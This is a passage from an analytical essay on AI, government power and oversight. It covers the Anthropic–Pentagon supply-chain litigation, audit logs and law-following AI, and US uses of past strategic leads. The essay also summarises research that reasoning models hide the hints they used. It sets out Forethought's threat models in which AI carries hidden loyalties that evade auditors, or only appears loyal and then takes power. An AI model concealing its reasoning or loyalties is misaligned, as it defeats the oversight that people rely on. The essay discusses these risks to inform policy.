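Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The older law lets him exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August.

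Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied on Trump's and Hegseth's statements and on the timing. Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and officials produced their justification one business day after Hegseth announced the decision.

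She also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Once the Pentagon installs Claude, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what officials type into it. The government conceded this and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model, and the same suspicion could apply to any software supplier.

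The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* covers the other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the Pentagon's ban while it considered the case. The judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

The court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. The second law, from 2018, covers technology that "any person" might manipulate so that it fails to work as intended. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation by Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

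*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, explains how both decisions can stand. Katsas did not dispute that the older law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic lacked one. He held that the newer law does not require one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought it did.

The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court concluded instead that the company's refusal of contract terms caused the designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin's account fits the evidence better. If the Pentagon had only wanted a more compliant supplier, it could have ended the contract, as Amodei had repeatedly offered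 to help it do. Hegseth would not have needed to tell every military contractor to shun the company.

The judges in Washington had a real problem to consider, because a model that refuses a legitimate order could get soldiers killed. But they treated the CDC's trouble with a commercial model as evidence about military work. Lin noted that the military used a separate version, Claude Gov, and that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract, so Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

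The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while civilian agencies may still use Anthropic's products. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

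### Should elected officials decide?

The government's argument about democracy, that voters elected Trump and not Amodei, is stronger than its argument about sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that control of military operations belongs to the commander-in-chief, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. If each supplier could set its own conditions, officers would have to check several companies' terms before an operation, and a company with strong political views could obstruct policies that voters had supported.

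Thayer (2026) makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's own warnings also weaken its position. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026) observes that the company had helped persuade people that frontier AI was powerful enough to need strict controls, and that the government then used the same argument as a reason not to leave the technology in private hands.

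One reply is that refusing to sell something is very different from vetoing a military operation. The Pentagon could use another company's model, build its own or do without. According to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026), former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials go further and argue that Anthropic's position strengthens the American lead in AI.

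Another reply is that Congress is elected too, and it has barely legislated on either of the disputed uses. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and agencies can already buy location data on Americans without a warrant. In practice, allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves most of the decision to the officials who want to use the technology.

The government is right that a company shouldn't have the final say on how a democracy fights. That is a good reason for Congress to write the limits itself, but it hardly justifies punishing a company that asked for limits before Congress acts. A supplier's refusal can also warn the public. If one of the telegraph companies that handed over telegrams under SHAMROCK had refused publicly, as Anthropic did, the programme might have ended much sooner.

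### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former legal adviser at the National Security Council, describes a deeper obstacle to oversight in *The Double Black Box* (2025). Security agencies are already a black box to most citizens because their work is classified, and a modern AI system is another because even its developers can't fully explain why it produces a particular answer. When an agency relies on such a system, outsiders may not know it is using AI, and its own officials may be unable to explain what the system did.

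If an analyst in the 1960s recommended putting a student on a watch list, an investigator could later find the memo and question its author, as the Church Committee often did. If an AI model gives the student a risk score of 87, the official who acted on the score may truthfully say he doesn't know how the model produced it. Congress would have trouble finding out whether the score was based on evidence of violence or on what the student read.

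The Pentagon itself raised part of this problem, the model's opacity. Michael warned that relying on Claude would mean operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, calling the model "a fundamental black box". But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. If opacity justifies the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, Congress also has reason to ask hard questions about whatever the Pentagon uses instead.

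Deeks suggested in 2023 that Congress could regulate high-risk AI in national security roughly as it regulates covert action, which requires the president's approval and a report to the intelligence committees. At least some members of Congress would then know that a system exists. But oversight of covert action also has a weakness, because a few members who learn of something in secret can't easily object to it in public.

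### Logs, auditors and whistleblowers

Forethought proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of how they use AI and treat them as federal records. Software could then search the logs and report suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee. AI could make an agency easier to audit, because the agency can record every instruction a model receives and every step it takes, while officials can talk in person without leaving a record.

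Claude Gov already has a crude version of this. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't stop anything, so the log's value depends on who reads it. An agency can easily build a way around a log, deliberately or not. FBI analysts, for example, had filters that let them pull up Americans' messages without the required records. A log is much more useful if users can't switch it off and someone outside the agency holds a copy, though that copy would be a valuable target for foreign spies.

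An auditor also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to explain its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Logs are better evidence of what officials asked for and what the system did than of the reasons for its actions.

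Congress would also need people able to read them. Forethought wants a larger role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, a technical advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. A president can't dismiss the head of the Accountability Office, which gives it a large advantage over the inspectors general and the privacy board. But intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits, so Congress would probably have to spell out the office's right to see classified systems. The incoming Democratic majority has more reason to insist on this than the outgoing majority did.

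Whistleblowers can report things that no log contains, such as an order to turn off logging. To take a complaint to Congress with legal protection, an intelligence employee usually has to go through an inspector general and the head of an agency. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Congress heard of it only because the inspector general told its intelligence committees that it existed. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020. Letting employees go directly to Congress would remove this obstacle, but fewer people will be in a position to notice an abuse as AI takes over work from clerks and analysts.

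### AI trained to follow the law

If fewer people are present to refuse an unlawful order, developers could train the AI to refuse it. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents, systems that act with some independence, to obey a broad set of laws even when the person instructing them says not to. They argue that developers have to build in this restraint because an AI agent, unlike even a loyal human henchman, can't fear prison. They would start with government, where an agent could do the most damage.

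How well a law-following AI system would limit government abuse depends largely on which laws count and how certain the system must be before it refuses. A model that refuses too readily would give the Pentagon a legitimate grievance, like the CDC's. One that refuses only plainly illegal orders would fail to stop most of the abuses that officials have justified with legal arguments. The surveillance court repeatedly approved the bulk collection of telephone records from 2006 until the program ended in 2015. A law-following system would presumably have collected the records too, unless its developers had trained it to overrule judges, which hardly anyone wants.

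A law-following AI also couldn't protect people from surveillance that no law forbids, such as the analysis of purchased data. Its protection would depend on which statutes Congress has passed.

Government AI that refuses improper orders would be more useful against flagrant abuses, such as an order to falsify election results or spy on a judge, than against less obvious ones. Forethought suggests a minimum version, in which the AI refuses to help undermine the constitutional order. Even this requires limits on who may retrain the model, since an official who can retrain it can remove the refusal.

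The September ruling for the Pentagon complicates the plan further. Katsas held that a developer who trains a model to refuse tasks is manipulating it, whatever the developer's motive. If that reading stands, a defense secretary might be able to exclude a law-following model as a supply chain risk because he fears it would block operations he considers lawful. A company then couldn't count on supplying such a model unless the Pentagon wanted it or Congress required it.

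## What the United States did abroad with earlier leads

Most of the limits on American security agencies protect Americans, so people in other countries depend on how the United States chooses to use its power. The United States has twice held a much larger lead than it now has in AI, first from 1945 to 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs, and again after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

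### The atomic monopoly

A few prominent people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to stop other countries from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a realistic country would destroy an unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons before that power became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy.

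President Truman never took this advice. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech. A week later the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

One reason for the restraint was that the United States had very few bombs. David Alan Rosenberg's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (1982) puts the number at nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but no surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

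Public opinion mattered too. In an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85% of Americans approved of using the bomb against Japan, but they didn't want another war. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, and in January 1946 thousands of soldiers in Manila demonstrated to be sent home sooner.

Officials also had moral objections. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, called an unprovoked attack "generally unacceptable to Americans". It also said such an attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union give in, so we can't tell from the paper which reason weighed more.

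The period after bombs became plentiful is a little more informative. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand. President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo that year whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment, and he decided against it. So scarcity can't fully explain American restraint. But by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs and could have used them on European cities. American leaders never faced the choice that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on, in which an attack would do them little harm and almost certainly work. They deserve credit for refusing to start a terrible war that they might not win, but that was a much easier test.

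### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its atomic monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its main thinker, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors alone might miss a weapons programme hidden inside a legal nuclear programme, but if only the authority could run dangerous plants, any such plant in national hands would be proof of cheating.

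Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June, and Baruch made it stricter by demanding automatic punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. The United States would hand over its knowledge and dispose of its bombs in stages, after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country first ban atomic weapons and destroy its stock within three months, and that governments settle the controls later. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

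Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own research while the United States still had bombs. If the arrangement had then collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to build more. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the only country with bombs and relied on Stalin's word that the Soviet Union would not build its own. A gentler offer might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, finds little reason to think he would have given it up.

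Aschenbrenner proposes offering China a share of the benefits of AI if it leaves the race. This offer has the same difficulty, because China would have to give up its best means of enforcing the bargain before it knew whether the United States would honour it.

The United States didn't fully share its atomic technology with its allies either. The same 1946 law that put civilians in charge of atomic energy cut off nearly all atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Many of the congressmen who passed it had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, the 1943 agreement on atomic cooperation with Britain, because Roosevelt had kept it secret. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An ally relying on an American promise to share AI would want it in a public treaty.

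### Germany and Japan under occupation

The best evidence that American power can create pluralism comes from West Germany and Japan in the same years. The occupiers removed the old rulers, legalised rival parties and held elections. General MacArthur's staff drafted a new Japanese constitution in about a week in February 1946, and Japanese women voted for the first time that April. In West Germany, the Americans, British and French let German politicians write the constitution of 1949, within limits. Both countries have remained democracies since.

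Germany also allows an unusually good comparison, because people with the same language and much the same history came under different occupiers. The Soviet zone became a one-party state that lasted until 1989. The winning power's political system made a large difference, which is consistent with premise 2 of the argument for an American lead.

South Korea fits the premise less well. The Americans occupied it from 1945 to 1948 and kept troops there afterwards, but it spent most of the next four decades under authoritarian rule. It was very poor in 1945 and had been a Japanese colony since 1910. By contrast, Germany and Japan had industrial economies and some earlier experience of parliaments and elections. The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, a summary by the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, adds that both countries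 had little ethnic or linguistic division. Both also had civil services that could still collect taxes and carry out reforms.

American control in both countries came from total military victory and large armies on the ground, and the atomic monopoly added little. The United States also interfered in Japanese politics afterwards, with the CIA secretly paying conservative politicians from the late 1950s. Their party, the Liberal Democrats, governed without a break until 1993, though it might well have done so without the money.

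### The democratic wave after 1991

Freedom House counted 69 electoral democracies in 1989 and 115 in 1995. This rapid increase as the Soviet Union collapsed is the strongest evidence for the view that an American lead spreads freedom.

In *Aftershocks* (2017), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky attributes such waves of reform to hegemonic shocks, which are sudden changes in the relative power of the leading states. He counts four in the 20th century: the two world wars, the Great Depression and the Soviet collapse. After a shock, the rising power can impose its system by force or draw countries in with trade, aid and protection. Its success may also make its institutions look better and lead other countries to copy them. In Gunitsky's statistical tests, shifts in power help predict waves of reform even after he controls for domestic conditions and the influence of neighbouring countries.

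His theory covers the spread of autocracy as well as democracy. The Depression hurt the democracies while Nazi Germany recovered, and a fascist wave followed. After 1945, the Soviet Union's new strength spread communism while American strength spread democracy. A Chinese lead could therefore produce an autocratic wave without conquest, if other governments concluded that one-party rule worked better.

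Carles Boix gives domestic conditions more weight. In *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011), he finds from data going back to the early 19th century that countries tend to become and stay democratic as they grow richer, but that great powers can strengthen or weaken this tendency. During the Cold War, the United States supported democracy in rich allied countries, where voters were unlikely to choose communism, and often preferred dictators in poor ones. It had less reason to prefer dictators after the Soviet Union collapsed.

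Two other studies support this view. Thad Dunning, in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid* (2004), found that Western aid was linked to more democracy in sub-Saharan Africa only in the years around and after the end of the Cold War. By then donors could threaten to withdraw their money, because recipients could no longer turn to Moscow. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2014) that most successful coups before 1991 left the plotters in lasting power, whereas most after 1991 led to competitive elections within five years. These findings are a real problem for the view that a power behaves better when it has a rival. Rivalry may have pushed Washington to desegregate schools at home, but it also gave Washington reasons to support dictators abroad.

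American power was only partly responsible for the wave of democratization that began in Portugal in 1974. The wave had reached much of Latin America, the Philippines and South Korea before the Berlin Wall fell. Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to send tanks into Eastern Europe in 1989 mattered at least as much as anything Washington did. The European Union then offered membership to countries that met its democratic conditions, a much larger reward than any the United States could offer.

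Some of the gains didn't last, including Russia's. Gunitsky expects such reversals because a shock leads rulers to hold elections even where elections have little support, and the pressure to hold them fades as the shock recedes. By Freedom House's count, global freedom began a long decline in 2006, when the United States still had by far the world's strongest armed forces. By then, the invasion of Iraq had made "democracy promotion" sound to many foreigners like a euphemism for war.

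### Covert regime change

*Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke, 2018) draws on a search of American archives for every US attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. It identifies 64 covert attempts and six open ones.

*Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews with O'Rourke's reply, reports that 25 of the covert attempts, or 39%, brought a US-backed government to power. Four of the six open attempts did so. The first 18 covert attempts against governments that were already American adversaries all failed. Covert action did worst against the dictatorships that people usually cite to justify it. It did best against weak countries that were both democracies and American allies, which had the most pluralism to lose.

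O'Rourke argues that security concerns explain American leaders' actions much better than ideology or business interests do. Her evidence counts against expecting American values to guide American power abroad, since officials who believed in democracy still overthrew elected governments when they feared how those governments might side in the Cold War. Secrecy made this easier, but War on the Rocks (2019) quotes her finding that "most operations failed to remain covert".

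The targeted countries were more likely than others to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards, especially where the attempt failed. It is hard to say how much of this the United States caused. She compares targets with countries that the United States left alone, but by her own account it acted only where it could find a plausible alternative to the existing government. Countries with an armed opposition ready to take American weapons were presumably already closer to civil war. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones helps a little, since the United States wanted a new government in both groups, but the governments that survived were often stronger and more repressive. Her success rates are more reliable because they don't have this problem.

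### Interference in elections

The political scientist Dov Levin studies a milder kind of intervention, in which a foreign power tries to help one side win an election. It may do this publicly, by promising aid or threatening to withdraw it, or secretly, with money or damaging information. His *Does foreign meddling in elections matter* counts 117 such interventions, excluding coups, by the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia between 1946 and 2000, in about one of every nine competitive national elections. Levin told WLRN (2016) that the Soviet Union and Russia account for 36 of them, which leaves 81 for the United States.

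On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's vote by about three percentage points, enough to change the winner of a close election. Open interventions worked better than secret ones. Great powers don't choose at random which elections to intervene in, so Levin has to estimate how each vote would have gone without the intervention, allowing for factors such as the economy and the previous result. His estimates could still be off if the intervening government knew something about the campaign that he can't measure.

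Some interventions probably helped pluralism. In 2000 the United States supported Vojislav Kostunica against Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, and promised to lift sanctions if Milosevic lost. Kostunica won 51.7% of the vote in the first round. Levin estimates that without American support he would have won about 46.5%, and that Milosevic might then have managed to steal the election.

Secret interventions seem to do more harm. Levin's *A Vote for Freedom* (2019) reports "suggestive evidence" that they make a democratic breakdown more likely, and that the size of the effect may depend on who intervenes. In an interview for the HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* (2024), Levin says this may be because covert interference can increase corruption, which makes people lose faith in democracy. The article also says American support for Boris Yeltsin in 1996 ultimately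 led to the rise of Vladimir Putin. That explanation seems too simple, given that Russia had just lost much of its economy.

The United States kept interfering after it won the Cold War. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the data to 2014 and increases the number of cases by 37.4%, though some are older interventions that Levin had missed. He repeated one of his main tests and found no sign that the effects changed after the Cold War.

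### What intervention did to democracy

A country targeted by a coup plot is often already in trouble, so if its democracy then declines, the intervention may have had nothing to do with it. The best studies try to account for this in different ways.

Easterly, Satyanath and Berger (2008), in *Superpower Interventions and Their Consequences for Democracy*, followed 127 countries through the Cold War in five-year periods. The CIA had helped to install leaders in 24 of them and Soviet intelligence in 16. They also counted periods when a superpower kept a leader in office. In simplified form, they estimated

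D(i, t+1) = βI(i, t) + ρD(i, t) + controls,

where D is the level of democracy in country i and I records whether a superpower intervened there in period t. Including D(i, t) means that they compare countries that were about equally democratic at the time, so they don't blame an intervention for repression that already existed.

But the CIA might have intervened where it expected democracy to collapse. To allow for this, Easterly and colleagues used instruments, which are factors that make an intervention more likely but should affect later democracy only through the intervention. The estimate depends on that last condition, which nobody can fully verify.

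One study found that American and Soviet interventions each reduced democracy by about 33% over the following five years. Its explanation is that both superpowers wanted their opponents suppressed, and that rulers can do this more easily without a parliament or courts to restrain them.

A revised version, *Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013), reached the same result for American interventions. The effect of Soviet interventions was about the same size but less statistically reliable. The harm faded once an intervention ended, so it was greatest where a superpower stayed for a long time. These findings concern the leaders each superpower installed or propped up. They don't mean that American and Soviet rule were equally bad, and a comparison of the two Germanies shows that they were not.

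*Forced to Be Free* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examines 70 cases in the 20th century in which one state forcibly removed another's leader, by invasion or by backing a coup. It matches each target with countries that had similar domestic conditions but no imposed regime change. On average, the targets gained little democracy compared with their matches, and American interventions did no better than those of other democracies.

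The results were worst when the intervening country replaced only the leader, as in the coups in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Organising elections and building institutions helped mainly in countries that were already fairly rich and united or had been democratic before. The weak, poor countries that are easiest to invade are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, thinks Downes and Monten's conclusion is mostly right but depends on which cases they count. They leave out El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise without removing its leader, and the peace settlement imposed on Bosnia. They also leave out failures such as the American-backed rebels in Angola. When they compare all countries, efforts to build institutions have a clear positive effect. Among matched countries, the effect barely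 reaches the weakest conventional level of statistical significance. Such efforts may therefore help more than the average suggests.

In an essay excerpted in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes also wrote that more than 40% of countries with an imposed regime have a civil war within ten years. This raw rate includes wars that would have happened anyway.

These studies measure only what happened inside the target countries. A defender of American policy can object that the interventions may also have helped to contain the Soviet Union, and so protected pluralism in places like West Berlin. Regressions on country-by-country records cannot show how the whole Cold War would have gone without the interventions. But supporting the objection would take evidence that the particular operations affected the outcome of the Cold War, and with a 39% success rate, many of them probably did not.

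### Secret money for free speech

The CIA also spent money abroad to support people who wanted to speak freely. It secretly paid for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, founded in West Berlin in 1950, which ran conferences and magazines for anti-communist writers, many of them on the left. Its best-known magazine was *Encounter*, published in London. The CIA also funded Radio Free Europe, which broadcast news and banned literature to Eastern Europe in local languages.

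Radio Free Europe did a lot of good. It employed exiles and reported strikes and arrests that official stations ignored, and dissidents such as Václav Havel later praised it. But in 1956 some of its broadcasts encouraged Hungarians to expect Western help that never came.

The secrecy created a different problem, because readers thought *Encounter* was independent and couldn't take its funding into account. In 1958 the magazine rejected a Dwight Macdonald essay that harshly criticized American life, after people at the Congress objected. Frances Stonor Saunders argues in *Who Paid the Piper?* (1999) that the money compromised the whole enterprise. Hugh Wilford replies in *The Mighty Wurlitzer* (2008) that the writers often ignored their sponsors and pursued their own aims. Wilford is probably right about most of what they published, but *Encounter* could still be useless as a critic of its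 patron even if it was honest about nearly everything else.

After journalists exposed the CIA's funding in 1966 and 1967, the Congress for Cultural Freedom lost much of its reputation and several of *Encounter*'s editors resigned. Radio Free Europe survived because the U.S. Congress began to fund it openly in the early 1970s, and it kept its audience. But a later government could publicly cut that funding. The Trump administration tried to cancel the broadcaster's grant in March 2025, and Radio Free Europe had to go to court for the money.

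### How far the comparison with AI goes

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that the United States is entering a period like its atomic monopoly of August 1945 to August 1949, though he calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect". He finds American self-restraint in the 1940s striking, but thinks Xi Jinping may not want to rely on such restraint now. China might instead move first, for instance by asserting control over Taiwan and its chip factories.

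The American atomic monopoly is a useful comparison for bargaining over AI, because the leading country and its rival would again argue over who gives up what first. But it is a poor guide to what a large lead in AI would let a country do. An atomic bomb could destroy Moscow, but it could not police the city, read Russians' letters or influence their votes. The United States needed soldiers to govern Germany and Japan, and those soldiers wanted to go home. AI could in principle do much of an occupier's work without getting tired or demanding to leave, which would remove one of the main reasons for American restraint in 1946.

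AI may also change how often covert action succeeds. O'Rourke blames past failures partly on vague orders, unreliable local partners and the target's own security services. An agency with very capable AI might rely less on exiles and military officers, and it could write propaganda for a hundred elections as easily as for one. But the target could use AI to catch it. Jon Lindsay, one of the reviewers quoted by Rovner and colleagues, expects cheaper technology to lead to more attempts at influence but less success, because governments will try it even when they don't care much about the result. That seems plausible while both sides have similar tools, but it is less reassuring for a small country whose defences are years behind.

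The lead after 1991 also differed from a lead in AI because it included the largest economy, the strongest armed forces and a network of alliances that other countries wanted to join. A seven-month lead in AI gives other governments much less reason to copy the American system, and Chinese companies already give away models that are nearly as good. If AI produced a lasting economic gap, Gunitsky's theory would predict another wave of imitation. Foreign governments would then judge how the leading country governed itself, and the United States has become a less attractive model since 2024.

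## How a lead could entrench power inside the leading country

The people who stopped abuses by American agencies were often people the government needed. Attorney General Palmer needed Louis Post's Labor Department to deport immigrants, and Nixon needed the IRS to audit his enemies. A government that replaced most of its officials and soldiers with AI would no longer depend on people like them, so the record of human agencies may not be a good guide to how American institutions would cope. Such people mattered a great deal in a recent emergency in South Korea.

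### Martial law in South Korea

At 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of anti-state activities. His decree banned political activity, and he sent soldiers and police to the parliament building. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the 300 members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of them could get inside and vote. About 1 a.m., 190 members voted unanimously to end it, and Yoon's cabinet lifted it at 4:30.

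Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) describes lawmakers breaking through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police. They got through partly because many of those soldiers and police did not try hard to stop them. Officers who controlled the airspace over central Seoul delayed the special forces' helicopters for about 40 minutes because nobody would explain the flights. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that he received an order from his commander to bring the lawmakers out, but told the troops coming behind him not to cross the bridge to parliament. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said he ignored a request to help find politicians on an arrest list. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, it credited the lawmakers' quick vote to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted efforts of soldiers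 and police.

Three months before Yoon declared martial law, his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, dismissed talk of it at his confirmation hearing by asking whether the military would even follow the order. CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction* reports that in February 2026 a judge found that the two men had conspired to subvert the constitutional order by sending troops to parliament. Yoon received a life sentence. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that he maintains the decree was lawful and that the appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027.

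Human loyalty can also work against the law. When investigators came to arrest Yoon in January 2025, about 200 of his guards and soldiers blocked them. The guards had prepared with barbed wire and human-chain drills, according to The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon’s 7-year jail sentence*. When the investigators returned twelve days later, most of the guards stood aside and Yoon went into custody.

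People can also refuse only the orders they recognise as wrong. In October 2024, two months before Yoon declared martial law, South Korean military drones flew over Pyongyang. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), an appeals court found in December 2026 that he had meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to the trash-carrying balloons North Korea had been sending south. Even if the court is right, a drone crew would have had little reason to think it was helping to overthrow the constitution.

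South Korean soldiers did not hold back in May 1980, when paratroopers crushed an uprising in Gwangju and killed more than 150 civilians. The officers of 2024 had grown up knowing about Gwangju, and some had seen generals go to prison for it. Refusal also has to be widespread to work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and sent the army in.

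### If machines had done the soldiers' work

Suppose Yoon had been able to send machines that obeyed only him. The helicopters would have left on time, because no officer would have asked what they were for. Robots could have sealed the building before 151 members got in, and no colonel would have stopped their reinforcements at the bridge. Even a successful vote might have changed nothing, because the machines would have stayed until Yoon told them to leave. The soldiers began to withdraw soon after the real vote, hours before he gave in.

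Machines could also have made the coup harder. If their designers had trained them to treat the assembly's vote as binding, they would have left parliament at once, without anyone having to risk a career. They might have refused to surround it in the first place. The most important decision is whom the machines should obey when a president's orders conflict with the law, and somebody has to make it before an emergency begins.

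This can matter even before an army is fully automated. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes this point and counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Established democracies have hardly ever had one, mainly because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The paper warns that AI could remove this protection.

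### Three ways to seize power with AI

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can both write plans and control robots. They acknowledge that the systems of 2025 were far from this.

They think a leader might openly make AI loyal to himself. For example, a government might hurry to buy robot soldiers during a war scare, and the president, as commander-in-chief, might insist that they follow his orders. The designers might also train them to follow the law, but nobody decides whether the law or the president's orders take priority. Each step seems reasonable, since a president does have authority over the army and nobody wants a weapon that might refuse orders in battle. But if a president later gives an illegal order, the robots may carry it out.

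An AI system could also be secretly loyal to someone. At present, hiding a loyalty in a leading model would take a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably notice. But if AI did most of a company's research, its chief executive could tell the research systems to build the next generation to serve him while appearing to serve everyone. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, including systems that the army later buys. Careful testing by the army might still miss it, because the company would know far more about hiding loyalties than the army's auditors would. Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought doesn't claim to know whether they will outpace methods of concealment.

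Even without robot armies, a few people could also gain power by keeping the strongest AI for themselves. Companies already use their best models internally before releasing them. They may hold back dangerous skills, such as advanced hacking, for much longer, with good reason. But a chief executive or a president could demand access that others don't have. He could then have the equivalent of millions of brilliant advisers, while his opponents had ordinary staff and older AI. He might use this advantage to win elections by a landslide and find weaknesses in the constitution, or take control of weapons that other people had built.

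These dangers make each other worse. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties in other systems, or to persuade a legislature that loyal robots are safe.

Soldiers and politicians have strong reasons to prevent an AI-enabled coup, since they would be among the first to lose power. A plotter would also have to trust his AI systems. If they only appeared loyal, they might help his coup succeed and then take power from him. This risk should worry a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups aren't always cautious. Yoon declared martial law even though his own defence minister had publicly doubted that the army would obey.

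Forethought hopes that some safeguards, such as the terms of AI companies' government contracts, will survive because no leader can remove them alone. The Anthropic dispute suggests that these terms offer less protection than Forethought hopes, since the Pentagon could change suppliers.

### A president who can direct every agency

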